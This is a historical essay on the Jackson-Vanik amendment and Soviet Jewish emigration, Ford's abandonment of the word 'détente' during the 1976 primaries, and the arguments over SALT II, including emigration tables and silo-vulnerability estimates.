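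Six days later Kissinger was in the Kremlin. The White House's *Kissinger/Brezhnev Talks in Moscow* (1974) shows Brezhnev reading from the letters and protesting that he had never agreed to a number. He said that only about 14,000 people wanted to leave, whereas Jackson had cited a backlog of more than 130,000. Counting applications could not have settled the disagreement, because people risked losing their jobs if they applied and so had good reason not to. Brezhnev also objected that Washington was offering ordinary tariffs for 18 months as a favour. He hit the table and said he could not accept that "gift". Judging by Kissinger's report to Ford, Brezhnev was bothered most by what he took to be a deliberately staged humiliation.

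Kissinger told him that the press conference had been "a trick of Jackson's", which was at best half true. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 18 October notes that Jackson held it "by prearrangement", and the transcript shows Jackson telling Ford the order in which the three legislators would speak. Kissinger may still have expected Jackson to keep the letters for the Senate, as he told Brezhnev. Either way, the White House had agreed to celebrate the deal publicly, even though the deal depended on discretion.

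On 26 October Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, gave Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had offered any assurances. Kissinger did not tell Congress. In December he told the Senate Finance Committee that it had to take the understanding on faith, and that the Soviets would repudiate an agreement if he confirmed it outright, according to JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment, with the waiver, by 88 votes to 0 on 13 December. Five days later the Soviet news agency Tass published Gromyko's letter, but Congress still passed the final bill.

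Brezhnev also had reasons unrelated to American politics to avoid a published promise on emigration. Arab governments objected to Soviet Jews moving to Israel, and Egypt's foreign minister had just demanded that Israel stop immigration for 50 years. Brezhnev was due to visit Cairo, and he had told the Politburo in 1973 that he did not want to quarrel with the Arabs.

### The cap on lending

While Kissinger and Jackson argued about emigration, Senator Adlai Stevenson III, an Illinois Democrat, added a lending limit to a separate Export-Import Bank bill. It capped new credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin 1974), the Soviet ambassador's record of his meetings, shows that Moscow took this badly. On 18 December he told Kissinger that $75 million a year was "next to nothing" in trade between two such large countries. Moscow could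 borrow without special conditions before 1974, but under the new law it would have to satisfy Congress on emigration and would then receive very little.

By Dobrynin's account, Kissinger said he hadn't known about the cap, and shouted at his deputy over the telephone for not telling him. But four months earlier, in August, Kissinger had warned Ford that the bank's bill would contain "a number of restrictions" on Soviet credits, and that these would weaken Moscow's incentive to allow emigration. He had understood the danger, though he may have missed the final terms. Kissinger told Ford in front of Dobrynin that the administration had concentrated on the trade bill and neglected the credit bill.

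The cap on loans and the publicity probably did different kinds of damage. Gromyko wrote his denial eight days after Jackson's press conference, before Congress had passed the cap, so the letters and the figure of 60,000 were enough to make Moscow disown the deal. But Moscow kept the denial private for almost eight weeks and published it as Congress was completing both bills. It might have tolerated some embarrassment if it had expected large loans.

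On 14 January 1975 the American government announced that Moscow "cannot accept a trading relationship" on the new legal terms (*Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States*, 1975). American Jewish leaders said the credit limit might be a significant factor in the refusal (JTA, *Jewish Leaders Dismayed*). Jackson's side seems to have reached a similar view, since Kissinger told Dobrynin the next day that Jackson had sent an aide to propose raising the limit to $1 billion.

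### Did the law help people leave?

The table shows Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, rounded from the series kept by the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American umbrella group. Other counts differ a little, such as Brezhnev's figure of 28,816 for 1972.

| Year | Emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 200 | |
| 1969 | 3,000 | SALT talks open |
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1971 | 13,000 | |
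| 1972 | 31,700 | SALT I; exit tax begins |
| 1973 | 34,700 | Exit tax stops; Arab–Israeli war |
| 1974 | 20,600 | Kissinger–Jackson letters |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Moscow rejects the trade terms |
| 1976 | 14,300 | |
| 1977 | 16,700 | |
| 1978 | 28,900 | |
| 1979 | 51,300 | SALT II signing; invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 21,500 | |
| 1981 | 9,400 | |
| 1982 | 2,700 | |
| 1983 | 1,300 | |
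| 1984 | 900 | |
| 1985 | 1,100 | Gorbachev takes office |
| 1986 | 900 | |
| 1987 | 8,200 | INF Treaty signing |
| 1988 | 19,000 | |
| 1989 | 71,000 | |
| 1990 | Over 180,000 | First American waiver, in December |

Kissinger argued that the law backfired. Emigration in 1975 was well under half the 1973 level and far below the 45,000 he had hoped to obtain quietly. But the fall began before the law passed. In August 1974 Jackson was already insisting on 1973 as the baseline because "this year is lower". Soviet officials said the situation in the Middle East had reduced applications. The Soviets may also have been reacting to the House vote of December 1973, so the amendment may have contributed to the fall even before it became law.

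Kissinger may have helped to produce the low emigration figures that he later blamed on the law. Dobrynin (1975), in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, reports that Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advised Moscow at a lunch on 15 January not to increase emigration for the time being. They argued that an increase would encourage the opponents of détente, while steady numbers would help the White House persuade Congress to separate trade from emigration. Dobrynin was writing for superiors who would have liked to hear this, and no American record of the lunch appears beside his.

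Defenders of the amendment credit it with lasting leverage. Richard Perle, who helped draft it, said at a 2010 conference that it had "a galvanizing effect on millions of Soviet citizens" (Wilson Center, *U.S.-Russian Relations*, 2010). The end of the exit tax supports the claim that Moscow responded to pressure. The yearly emigration figures support it less, because the same law was in force when 51,300 people left in 1979 and when 900 left in 1984. In 1979 Moscow came closer to Jackson's benchmark than ever before, but that October President Carter gave a waiver to China and not to the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders had little reason to expect a reward for complying.

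Leverage seems to have worked better on smaller countries. Romania accepted a waiver in April 1975 and Hungary in 1978. Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceausescu, had told Javits that the conditions would be no problem, but in 1988 he gave up his country's trade status rather than keep meeting them.

The general state of US–Soviet relations fits most of the emigration figures in the table better than either claim does. Emigration rose as the signing of SALT II approached, collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan and recovered as Gorbachev and Reagan reached agreement on missiles. But the state of relations does not explain why emigration was low in 1975, when Ford and Brezhnev were still meeting and the Helsinki conference succeeded. This is the best evidence that the trade dispute did some harm for a year or two. The table also cannot separate the effect of better relations after 1985 from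 that of Gorbachev's domestic reforms, which would have let more people leave anyway.

Soviet Jewish activists mostly kept defending the amendment. In January 1975 Alexander Lerner, a leading Moscow refusenik, predicted that "the emigration process will continue", according to the Jewish Observer's *Soviet rejection of the Trade Bill* (1975). When Kissinger and others began saying the law had hurt Soviet Jews, seventy activists signed a letter supporting it. The former refusenik whose history appears on the Wende Museum's site blames Stevenson, saying his cap shrank the reward until Moscow lost interest. Sam Kliger, another former refusenik, called the amendment a human rights victory at the 2010 conference but thought it was time to release Russia from it. These people campaigned, often at great risk, and their views may not represent those of people who simply waited for a visa in the years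 when almost nobody got one.

### Half a century of renewals

Ford's officials began trying to change the law almost at once. Kissinger told Dobrynin that Congress might revise it by the spring of 1976. Dobrynin pointed out that 1976 was an election year, and both Kissinger and Rockefeller conceded they would have to finish in 1975. JTA's *Drive Under Way to Change U.S. Law on Soviet Trade* describes the administration working with an American–Soviet business council that included 140 American companies and banks. The effort failed, and the Soviet Union did not receive its first waiver until December 1990, a year before it dissolved.

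By then the yearly renewal had become mainly a debate about China. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a single house of Congress could not overturn a president's decision in this way, and in 1990 Congress switched to joint resolutions, which a president can veto. Opponents of a waiver then needed two thirds of both houses to override a veto. They kept trying because the law gave them a fixed date every summer to attack the president's policy. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, members introduced resolutions against China's waiver in every session from 1990 until its permanent trade status took effect in January 2002. The House passed them in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate never did. In 1992 Congress also passed two bills that would have put new conditions on China's status. President Bush vetoed both, and the Senate upheld the vetoes.

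Hardly any of this was about emigration. Pregelj lists forced labour, religious freedom, the trade deficit, weapons proliferation and the exchange rate among the reasons members gave. In 1974 Kissinger correctly expected the same debate every year, though he was thinking of the Soviet Union. President Bill Clinton signed the law making China's status permanent in October 2000, 21 years after Carter's waiver.

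Russia stayed under the amendment longer. Clinton certified in September 1994 that it fully respected the freedom to emigrate, yet Congress did not release it for another 18 years. One reason is that a president could preserve ordinary tariffs by sending Congress a report twice a year, so few companies had an urgent reason to lobby for repeal. Voting for repeal was also politically risky because it could look like approval of Russia's conduct on other matters. Mark Talisman, Vanik's former chief of staff, warned in 2010 that Congress could probably never pass such a law again. He remembered Vanik wanting the amendment to last for ever, although Pregelj reports that Vanik came to favour repeal.

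The amendment also had no expiry date, so ending it for a particular country required a majority in both houses. Future presidents would need the same majorities to lift any permanent restriction in the 2026 bills on chip exports to China.

Keeping Russia under the law became a bigger problem for American exporters in August 2012, when Russia joined the World Trade Organization. Members must give one another ordinary tariffs without conditions, and American exporters stood to miss the tariff cuts that Russia was giving everyone else. Congress agreed to release Russia but, in exchange, added sanctions to the same bill. They were named after Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian tax adviser who had accused officials of fraud and died in a Moscow jail in 2009. The sanctions barred Russians responsible for his death or for other serious abuses from entering the United States and froze their American assets.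 The House passed the bill by 365 votes to 43 and the Senate by 92 to 4, and President Barack Obama signed it on 14 December 2012. The act released only Russia and Moldova from Jackson–Vanik and left the 1974 conditions in force for the other countries still under it, although the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union* describes the act as the amendment's repeal.

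## Why did President Ford stop using the word "détente" in 1976?

Ford's dispute with Jackson over Soviet emigration had mostly pitted him against a Democratic Congress. A year later, he had to defend détente to Republicans because Ronald Reagan, a former governor of California, was challenging him for the party's 1976 presidential nomination. On 1 March 1976, eight days before the Florida primary, Ford stopped using the word "détente" and began calling his policy "peace through strength". His spokesman insisted that the policy itself had not changed. The SALT II talks had already stalled by then, probably in part because Ford feared the Republican right.

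### A president without a national following

Ford had won elections only in his Michigan congressional district when Nixon made him vice president in December 1973. Nixon resigned eight months later, and Ford became president without ever having run a national campaign. Schapsmeier and Schapsmeier report in *The Reagan Challenge*, a draft biography of Ford, that he twice offered Reagan a cabinet post, but Reagan joined the race anyway. To appease conservatives, Ford also let his vice president, the liberal Republican Nelson Rockefeller, withdraw from the 1976 ticket in November 1975. Ford later accused himself of "cowardice" for it.

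Americans also thought Ford was more willing to make deals with Moscow than they were. *Making Foreign Policy at the Grassroots* (Brenes, 2014) cites a national survey from late 1975 that used a scale from 1 (most willing to reach agreements with the Soviet Union) to 7 (completely opposed). On average, people put themselves at 3.9 and Ford at 2.9.

Recent events abroad made détente harder to defend. South Vietnam, which the United States had supported for two decades, collapsed in April 1975. That autumn the Soviet Union sent weapons and Cuba sent thousands of troops to support one side in Angola's civil war. Ford secretly funded two rival groups until Congress banned the aid, and he signed the ban in February 1976 because it was part of the defence budget. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records his complaint that Congress was letting Moscow operate "with impunity", but Republicans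 could still blame him for the outcome in Angola.

In the National Security Archive's 1997 *Interview with Gerald Ford*, Ford said Angola had been a purely African problem and not a factor in détente. But during the Angolan conflict, he had told reporters that the Soviet Union was "not helping the cause of détente" there. Kissinger went further in March 1976, warning that détente could not survive any more Angolas, according to The Press's *Blow to detente* (1976).

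### Helsinki and Solzhenitsyn

Ford signed the Helsinki Accords on 1 August 1975. Many Republicans had spent thirty years condemning the 1945 Yalta conference, where they believed Franklin Roosevelt had abandoned Eastern Europe to Stalin. President Profiles' *Gerald R Ford Foreign affairs* describes how they and Americans with roots in the region were angry that a Republican president now seemed to have ratified Soviet control there. Reagan said the accords put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations".

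The White House passed up one chance to answer this charge. A draft of Ford's departure remarks included a reminder that the United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, then his deputy, wanted the remarks to be positive. Scowcroft called the passage a "disaster", according to Burr (2014), in *Kissinger to Ford*, and Ford gave a more cheerful statement without it.

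Ford later argued that the critics had misread the document, because it allowed borders to change peacefully and its human rights promises became a "time bomb" under the Soviet bloc. Dissidents did use those promises, which partly supports his argument, but they did most of their work after Republicans voted in 1976.

Ford made a second mistake that summer when he declined to meet Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the exiled Russian writer who had exposed the Soviet labour camps. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, told the White House that Solzhenitsyn wanted to meet the president. Kissinger and other advisers feared that a meeting would endanger the SALT II talks, so Ford said his schedule was full. Someone leaked the refusal to the press, and conservatives were furious. Ford then said he would be glad to see Solzhenitsyn after Helsinki, but they never met. His personal aide, Terry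 O'Donnell, later called the episode "a real mistake", according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Republican Primaries*.

The Helsinki Accords and Ford's snub of Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn hurt the president more together than either would have alone. A voter who had never read the accords could understand that Ford had met Brezhnev but not Brezhnev's best-known critic.

### Reagan's case against Ford

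When Reagan entered the race in November 1975, he ran mainly against the federal government. He did ask in his fundraising letter what the United States was getting in return for its deals with Moscow, and whether it could trust communists. "I don't like the answers I come up with," he wrote. But in polls for his campaign that winter, only 7 per cent of Republican voters in Illinois and 13 per cent in New Hampshire called foreign policy the most important issue, while about 40 per cent in each state named the economy.

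Reagan's main domestic proposal, to move $90 billion of federal programmes to the states, soon got him into trouble. Ford asked voters in New Hampshire, which had no state income tax, how they would pay for the programmes. Ford won the primary there on 24 February by fewer than 1,600 votes.

Before the Florida primary, Reagan turned to foreign policy, charging that the United States had become "number two" in a world where it was "dangerous, if not fatal, to be second best". He said Kissinger's time in charge had "coincided precisely with the loss of United States military supremacy", and he accused Ford and Kissinger of refusing to let Cuban troops in Angola interfere with détente. He also attacked negotiations, begun under President Lyndon Johnson, to hand control of the Panama Canal to Panama.

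Ford replied that American nuclear forces were more accurate, better protected and more numerous than Soviet ones. The United States did have more warheads, but not more launchers.

### How the word went

Ford had disliked the word for months. On 19 August 1975 he told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that "détente" was confusing and he wished there were a simple English substitute, but "unfortunately, there isn't". In November he said on television that he was "not sure that is the best word". He still defended the policy by name, saying on 3 January 1976 that it would be "very unwise" for a president to abandon détente (Ford, 1976, *Interview for an NBC News Program on American Foreign Policy*).

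Ford changed course two months later. At a press briefing on 2 March, his press secretary, Ron Nessen, confirmed that Ford had said the day before that he no longer wanted to use the word (White House, 1976). On 5 March, a student in Peoria, Illinois, asked Ford about criticism of détente. Ford answered that "we are going to forget the use of the word detente" (Ford, 1976, *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session at the Everett McKinley Dirksen Forum*). He added that he had told the American Legion the same thing in August, which was an exaggeration. In his speech before the questions, he twice promised "peace through strength".

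Ford dropped the word on 1 March, three weeks before Reagan won his first primary, in North Carolina on 23 March. Ford had just won New Hampshire and was ahead in Florida, so he was protecting a lead. Some popular accounts wrongly place the change after Reagan's primary victories.

Nessen denied that the decision had anything to do with the primaries and said Ford had simply been answering a question. But the polls Nessen cited gave Ford a good electoral reason to drop the word. In a Harris poll, 62 per cent favoured looking for areas of agreement with Russia and China, but Nessen said support fell in other polls when the question included the word "détente". Time's *Taking Semantic Cover* concluded that Ford was protecting himself from attacks on the policy.

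The new phrase emphasised defence spending more. In Peoria, Ford boasted of proposing the two largest peacetime defence budgets in American history. But he also defended grain sales to the Soviet Union and the SALT II ceilings he had agreed with Brezhnev at Vladivostok. When reporters asked Kissinger for a substitute he could accept, he suggested "peaceful coexistence", a phrase Soviet leaders had used for decades.

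### From North Carolina to Kansas City

Reagan kept attacking détente after Ford stopped using the word. Ford won Florida with 53 per cent and Illinois with about 60 per cent, and his campaign began to expect Reagan to withdraw. Reagan's manager, John Sears, suggested that withdrawing would be easier if Ford softened his criticism of Reagan, and Ford agreed. Reagan heard that his own staff were discussing withdrawal and fought harder. He bought half an hour on 15 of North Carolina's 17 television stations to attack détente and the Panama Canal negotiations, and won the state with 52 per cent. Dick Cheney, Ford's chief of staff, later called easing off there "our most serious mistake".

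On 1 May Reagan won all 96 delegates in Texas, and he soon won Indiana, Georgia, Alabama and Nebraska as well. Ford recovered by winning Michigan easily on 18 May.

It is hard to judge how much of this was a vote against détente. The Panama Canal seems to have moved more voters in Texas and North Carolina than missiles did. Texas also let Democrats vote in the Republican primary, and many who had supported George Wallace, the conservative governor of Alabama, crossed over to Reagan. Brenes stresses the role of places that depended on military spending. Reagan carried three of the four counties around Fort Bragg, a large army base in North Carolina, but his share across the four was about 55 per cent, only slightly higher than his statewide share.

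Foreign policy mattered more to Republicans by the end. In a poll of California voters in late May, 14 per cent called it their leading concern, close behind the economy at 18 per cent and smaller government at 16 per cent. Those voters trusted Reagan over Ford on foreign policy by 33 points. California was Reagan's home state, so his advantage was probably smaller elsewhere.

Neither Ford nor Reagan had enough delegates to win when the Republicans met in Kansas City in August. Ford won the nomination by 1,187 votes to 1,070. He needed 1,130, so losing 58 delegates would have denied him victory on the first ballot. Sixteen of his votes came from Mississippi, whose 30 delegates Reagan had expected to win as a bloc.

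Before that vote, Reagan's supporters added a plank called "Morality in Foreign Policy" to the party platform. It praised Solzhenitsyn, warned that agreements like Helsinki must not take away the hope of freedom, and rejected secret agreements and one-sided favours to Moscow. It also used the word "détente", which Ford had stopped using in March.

Kissinger threatened to resign if the plank passed. Tom Korologos, one of Ford's convention managers, told him that if he was going to resign, he should "do it now. We need the votes." Kissinger stayed. The plank passed because Ford's team chose not to fight it, hoping to unite the party. Ford therefore ran for election on a platform that criticised his own diplomacy. The plank had no legal force, but it showed how little support Kissinger's approach had among Republican activists.

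### Did the primary stop SALT II?

At Vladivostok in 1974 Ford and Brezhnev had agreed that each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and that 1,320 of the missiles could carry multiple warheads. Ford later reckoned that this settled 90 to 95 per cent of the treaty. The remaining disputes were over two weapons:

- **The Backfire** was a new Soviet bomber. American officials feared it could reach the United States and wanted to limit it. Moscow said it was a medium-range aircraft and did not belong in the talks.
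- **Cruise missiles** are small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead. The United States was developing long-range versions to launch from aircraft, ships, submarines and land, and Moscow wanted to restrict those that could fly more than 600 kilometres.

The disputes over the Backfire bomber and cruise missiles began before Reagan's campaign. Brezhnev rejected an American compromise on the Backfire in October 1975, according to minutes at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. On 22 December, Scowcroft (1975), in *NSC Meeting*, called the two weapons "the two key problems". Ford told the National Security Council that he had been unable to move since Vladivostok "because of the Backfire and cruise missile problems".

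Kissinger still thought he could finish the treaty. On 10 December 1975 he told Ford by telephone that an agreement was "within our grasp" and that "we can smash our opponents". He mainly meant the Pentagon under its new defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. In January he went to Moscow with an offer to ban long-range cruise missiles on submarines and to count Backfires built after October 1977 towards the limit of 2,400. While he was away, defence officials persuaded Ford to abandon the State Department's approach and postpone the hardest questions.

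The United States retreated in its proposal of 16 February, which left cruise missiles launched from ships, submarines and land largely unsettled. Both sides would hold off deploying them until January 1979 but could keep building and testing them. Brezhnev replied on 17 March that the United States had withdrawn the submarine ban it had accepted in January, and called this a "movement backward". He also urged Ford not to give in to "momentary considerations", presumably the election. The next day Ford told his advisers that they might be "forced to suspend the talks for 1976", according to a White House memorandum of the meeting. Rumsfeld suggested, among other options, postponing the talks until 1977.

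Burr argues that Ford gave way to the Pentagon because he feared criticism from the Republican right, especially if the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the treaty. Garthoff, the former SALT official, likewise concluded that Ford shelved détente until after the election. The dates support a version of this claim in which Ford was responding to a threat he expected. He retreated in January, a month before the first primary and before Reagan made foreign policy his main theme. The Pentagon had military reasons to protect cruise missiles, but Reagan's challenge made it politically riskier for Ford to overrule the generals.

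It is less clear that Ford would have reached a treaty without the primary. Kissinger's confidence is weak evidence, because he badly wanted an agreement. Even his January offer counted some Backfire bombers, which Moscow had said it would not accept. In a radio address on 28 October 1976, five days before he lost the general election, Ford still described the negotiations as 90 per cent complete. Jimmy Carter, who beat him, faced no Republican primary but did not finish the treaty until June 1979, partly because he first asked Moscow for deeper cuts.

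## Why did SALT II never reach a Senate vote?

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Carter needed 67 votes in the Senate, and by December it was doubtful that he had them. Then Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate, which never took place. The invasion ended the treaty's chances, but the Senate had already gone six months without voting on it, for other reasons.

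### What the treaty limited

SALT I limited only missile launchers and let Moscow keep more of them than the United States. SALT II also counted bombers and set equal ceilings for both countries, as Henry Jackson's 1972 amendment had demanded. The limits below are from The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

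| Weapons | Limit for each country |
|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles on land and at sea | 1,200 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles on land | 820 |
| Warheads on each land-based missile | No more than in past tests, with a maximum of 10 |
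| Heavy land-based missiles | No additional launchers |
| New types of land-based missile | One, which could not be heavy |

The treaty would have run until the end of 1985. An attached protocol, lasting until the end of 1981, would have barred both countries from deploying mobile long-range missiles on land, or cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres on land, ships or submarines.

These limits required few cuts. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported in April 1979 that the United States had about 2,240 launchers and bombers, already below the final ceiling. The Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 250, probably ageing missiles from the early 1960s. The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the treaty as "modest but useful", according to *President Carter's Admirable Arms Control Legacy* (2025) by Walter Slocombe, who ran the Pentagon's SALT task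 force under Carter.

### The four main objections

Critics said the treaty was unequal despite its equal ceilings, because it banned additional heavy missile launchers when the Soviet Union had 308 heavy missiles and the United States had none. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, General Rowny, who had represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks and then retired to oppose the treaty, put the Soviet advantage in throw-weight at three and a half to one. *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, an article on the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly's website, calculated that the treaty would let Moscow put ten warheads on each heavy missile and six on each of another 512 multiple-warhead missiles, for a total of 6,152.

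The administration replied that Moscow would build more without a treaty. George Seignious, the director of the arms control agency, estimated that the Soviet Union could have more than 1,100 land-based multiple-warhead missiles by 1985 without the treaty's limit of 820. John Lehman, a critic of the treaty who later became Reagan's navy secretary, thought it would stop at about 900 even without the limit. The treaty would therefore prevent more than 280 missiles by Seignious's estimate but only about 80 by Lehman's. Both estimates appear in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), a collection of arguments for and against the treaty.

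Soviet documents give Lehman some support. Podvig counts 778 such missiles in 1985 and doubts that arms control limited the programme. Moscow planned for 6,200 to 6,500 land-based warheads, close to the total that alarmed the treaty's opponents. The limit on warheads per missile may have mattered more. Before the treaty, Soviet designers considered putting as many as 38 warheads on a heavy missile. Podvig calls the ban on adding warheads a success for arms control, though he allows that the designers may simply have found the idea impractical.

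The treaty did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber, which had divided the two governments since 1975. In Vienna, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not increase its rate of Backfire production, and he separately confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that he considered the commitments in the statement essential to the treaty (Federation of American Scientists, 1979). At that rate, Moscow could still build about 195 more Backfires before the treaty expired. The strategist Edward Luttwak complained that Moscow could scrap obsolete bombers to meet the treaty's ceiling and replace them with Backfires, which did not count.

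The administration could point out that the treaty also left out American aircraft in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union. This was a reasonable exchange, but the British strategist Laurence Martin objected that even if the agreement kept the Backfire from threatening the United States, the bomber could still threaten America's allies.

Verification became a much bigger problem when the Iranian revolution closed the CIA's listening posts near the Soviet border. The posts had intercepted the performance data that Soviet missiles sent to engineers on the ground during test flights. Satellites could still count silos, but SALT II also limited the missiles inside them. For example, it classed a missile as a new type if its size or weight changed by more than 5 per cent, and checking this required test data. The treaty banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification, which the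 administration took to include encoding such data.

Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, broadly supported SALT but intended to oppose the treaty unless convinced that the United States could verify it. He told Carter that the loss of the Iranian posts especially worried him. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, answered that no "significant violation" could escape detection. Luttwak cited the CIA director's testimony that it would take five years to acquire the capabilities to verify the treaty reliably.

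Brown and Luttwak could both have been right, because they were using different standards. Brown was promising to detect cheating large enough to change the military balance. Luttwak wanted to know whether the United States could check each provision. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, held back his support until he had seen the intelligence. In July he told senators that he now shared Brown's view, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979).

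Critics objected to the protocol because it restricted cruise missiles, in which the United States had a technical lead. Senator John Tower, a Texas Republican, warned that Moscow could catch up while American weapons were restricted. Lehman said that ground-launched cruise missiles could take over the nuclear role of some 600 fighter-bombers in Europe. The administration replied that it could keep developing the banned missiles, and that none would be ready before the protocol expired. Luttwak said that officials had arranged the schedule to produce that result. The first American ground-launched cruise missiles reached Europe in late 1983, so the protocol would have done little harm if it had expired on time.

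### Could a first strike destroy America's missiles?

Soviet heavy missiles caused the most alarm because Paul Nitze had warned of a first strike on American silos. The 308 missiles could carry ten warheads each, or 3,080 in total. Attacking each of the 1,054 American silos with two warheads would use 2,108 warheads, or about 211 missiles. Moscow would still have 97 heavy missiles and the rest of its arsenal to threaten American cities.

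Aiming more than two warheads at each silo would probably not help an attacker, because the first explosions would destroy or deflect warheads arriving later. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) explains that this effect, called fratricide, limits an attacker to one or two explosions per target.

If each of the two warheads aimed at a silo destroys it with probability *p*, independently of the other, the silo survives with probability (1 − *p*)². The expected number of surviving silos is then 1,054 × (1 − *p*)².

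| Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Share of silos destroyed by two | Silos surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 42 |
| 70% | 91% | 95 |
| 50% | 75% | 264 |
| 30% | 51% | 516 |

In 1981 American intelligence estimated that Moscow could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of US missile silos, and that this would rise to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. If two warheads were aimed at each silo and succeeded or failed independently, those figures imply that a single warhead had a roughly 50 to 55 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1981 and would have a 68 per cent chance by the mid-1980s.

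That chance depends heavily on accuracy, which engineers usually measure as the distance *m* from the target within which half of all warheads land. If a warhead must land within a distance *r* to destroy the silo, its chance of success is 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*m*)²). The following figures use an illustrative *r* of 300 metres. If *m* is 250 metres, in the middle of the American estimate for the new Soviet missiles, each warhead has a 63 per cent chance and about 143 silos survive. If *m* is 370 metres, Podvig's figure for the new heavy missile, the chance falls to 37 per cent and about 424 silos survive. An intelligence error of 120 metres therefore changes the number of surviving silos threefold.

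Even these figures assume that every Soviet missile works. In his own, more detailed model, Podvig assumes that 85 per cent do, and finds that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

Even without seeing Soviet test results, senators could have known in 1979 that the danger to American land-based missiles was uncertain. Eighteen months before the signing of SALT II, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that Soviet missiles with a typical miss of 1,200 to 1,500 feet would destroy only 40 to 60 per cent of them. A typical miss of 600 feet would raise the figure above 90 per cent, but there would still be a 5 per cent chance that the attack would destroy only three quarters. A Soviet leader would also have had to order the attack without having tried anything like it.

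Supporters of the treaty also pointed out that land-based missiles were only part of the American arsenal. Submarines carried about half of its warheads, and bombers about half of its capacity to destroy large areas. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive a strike on the silos. In a 1980 estimate that Podvig quotes, the CIA judged that the surviving forces could still destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy.

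Nitze and other critics accepted that the United States could still retaliate against cities, but they doubted that a president would do it, because Moscow would have enough weapons left to destroy American cities in return. The critics wanted weapons that could survive an attack and then destroy the remaining Soviet missiles, which most existing submarine missiles were not accurate enough to do. The Congressional Budget Office warned that Moscow might not be able to tell such weapons from a first-strike force, and in a crisis it might fire early to avoid losing its own missiles.

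The vulnerability argument was a weak reason to reject SALT II, since rejection would not have removed any Soviet missiles. Nitze's preferred remedy was to build many cheap shelters and move missiles among them, so that an attacker would have to target every shelter. This works only if the attacker has too few warheads to do so, which makes a limit on warheads useful. Nitze's older argument, that a treaty would make Congress less willing to pay for new weapons, was better.

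By 1983 officials were less alarmed about a Soviet first strike. A presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, Ford's former national security adviser, judged a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible and recommended putting the new MX missile in existing silos. Interviews later published by the National Security Archive showed that a Soviet Defence Ministry study had concluded in 1968 that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

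### From Vienna to Afghanistan

Carter began campaigning for the treaty before it was signed. On 9 May 1979, Brown and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, announced that the main negotiations were over. Two days later, Carter told a group of editors that rejecting the treaty would have "the most devastating consequences" for the country and world peace. The Office of the Historian also records him admitting that the treaty was "not perfect" and that he could have written a better one without the Soviets.

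The Foreign Relations Committee opened its hearings on 9 July under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat who supported the treaty. Vance and Brown testified first. Brown later told the Armed Services Committee that matching an unrestrained Soviet build-up could cost an extra $10 billion to $30 billion over five years. Rowny, who testified on 12 July, argued that Moscow needed the treaty more than Washington did and that the United States could still negotiate a fairer one.

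Rowny's suggestion raised the question of whether to amend the treaty. On 25 July Toon advised senators against any change that would force a renegotiation. He said Moscow would at best reopen points it had already conceded, "unraveling the whole fabric of the treaty", and at worst refuse to talk. Brezhnev had given the same warning in his toast at Vienna, and Toon thought this was a time to take Soviet statements at face value. If he was right, any substantial amendment would kill the treaty.

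Henry Kissinger testified on 31 July, and again before the Armed Services Committee two days later. He worried that American missiles were vulnerable, and even more that Soviet ones were becoming harder to destroy, which he thought would weaken America's ability to protect its allies. Like several undecided senators, he wanted higher defence spending to accompany the treaty.

The treaty had come through the summer hearings without an obvious setback. Then, on 30 August, Church announced that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade of 2,000 to 3,000 troops in Cuba. Church, who faced a difficult re-election campaign in a conservative state, said the Senate would not approve SALT II while the brigade remained. Carter made matters worse on 7 September by declaring the situation unacceptable, which implied that he could change it. Moscow replied that the troops were there to train Cubans and had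 been for years.

Officials searching old files then found that Soviet troops had been in Cuba since the missile crisis of 1962 and that American intelligence had lost track of them. The force was small and had no ships or aircraft with which to attack the United States. The brigade stayed in Cuba, and on 1 October Carter accepted Soviet assurances about its role, announced more surveillance of the island and urged the Senate to return to the treaty.

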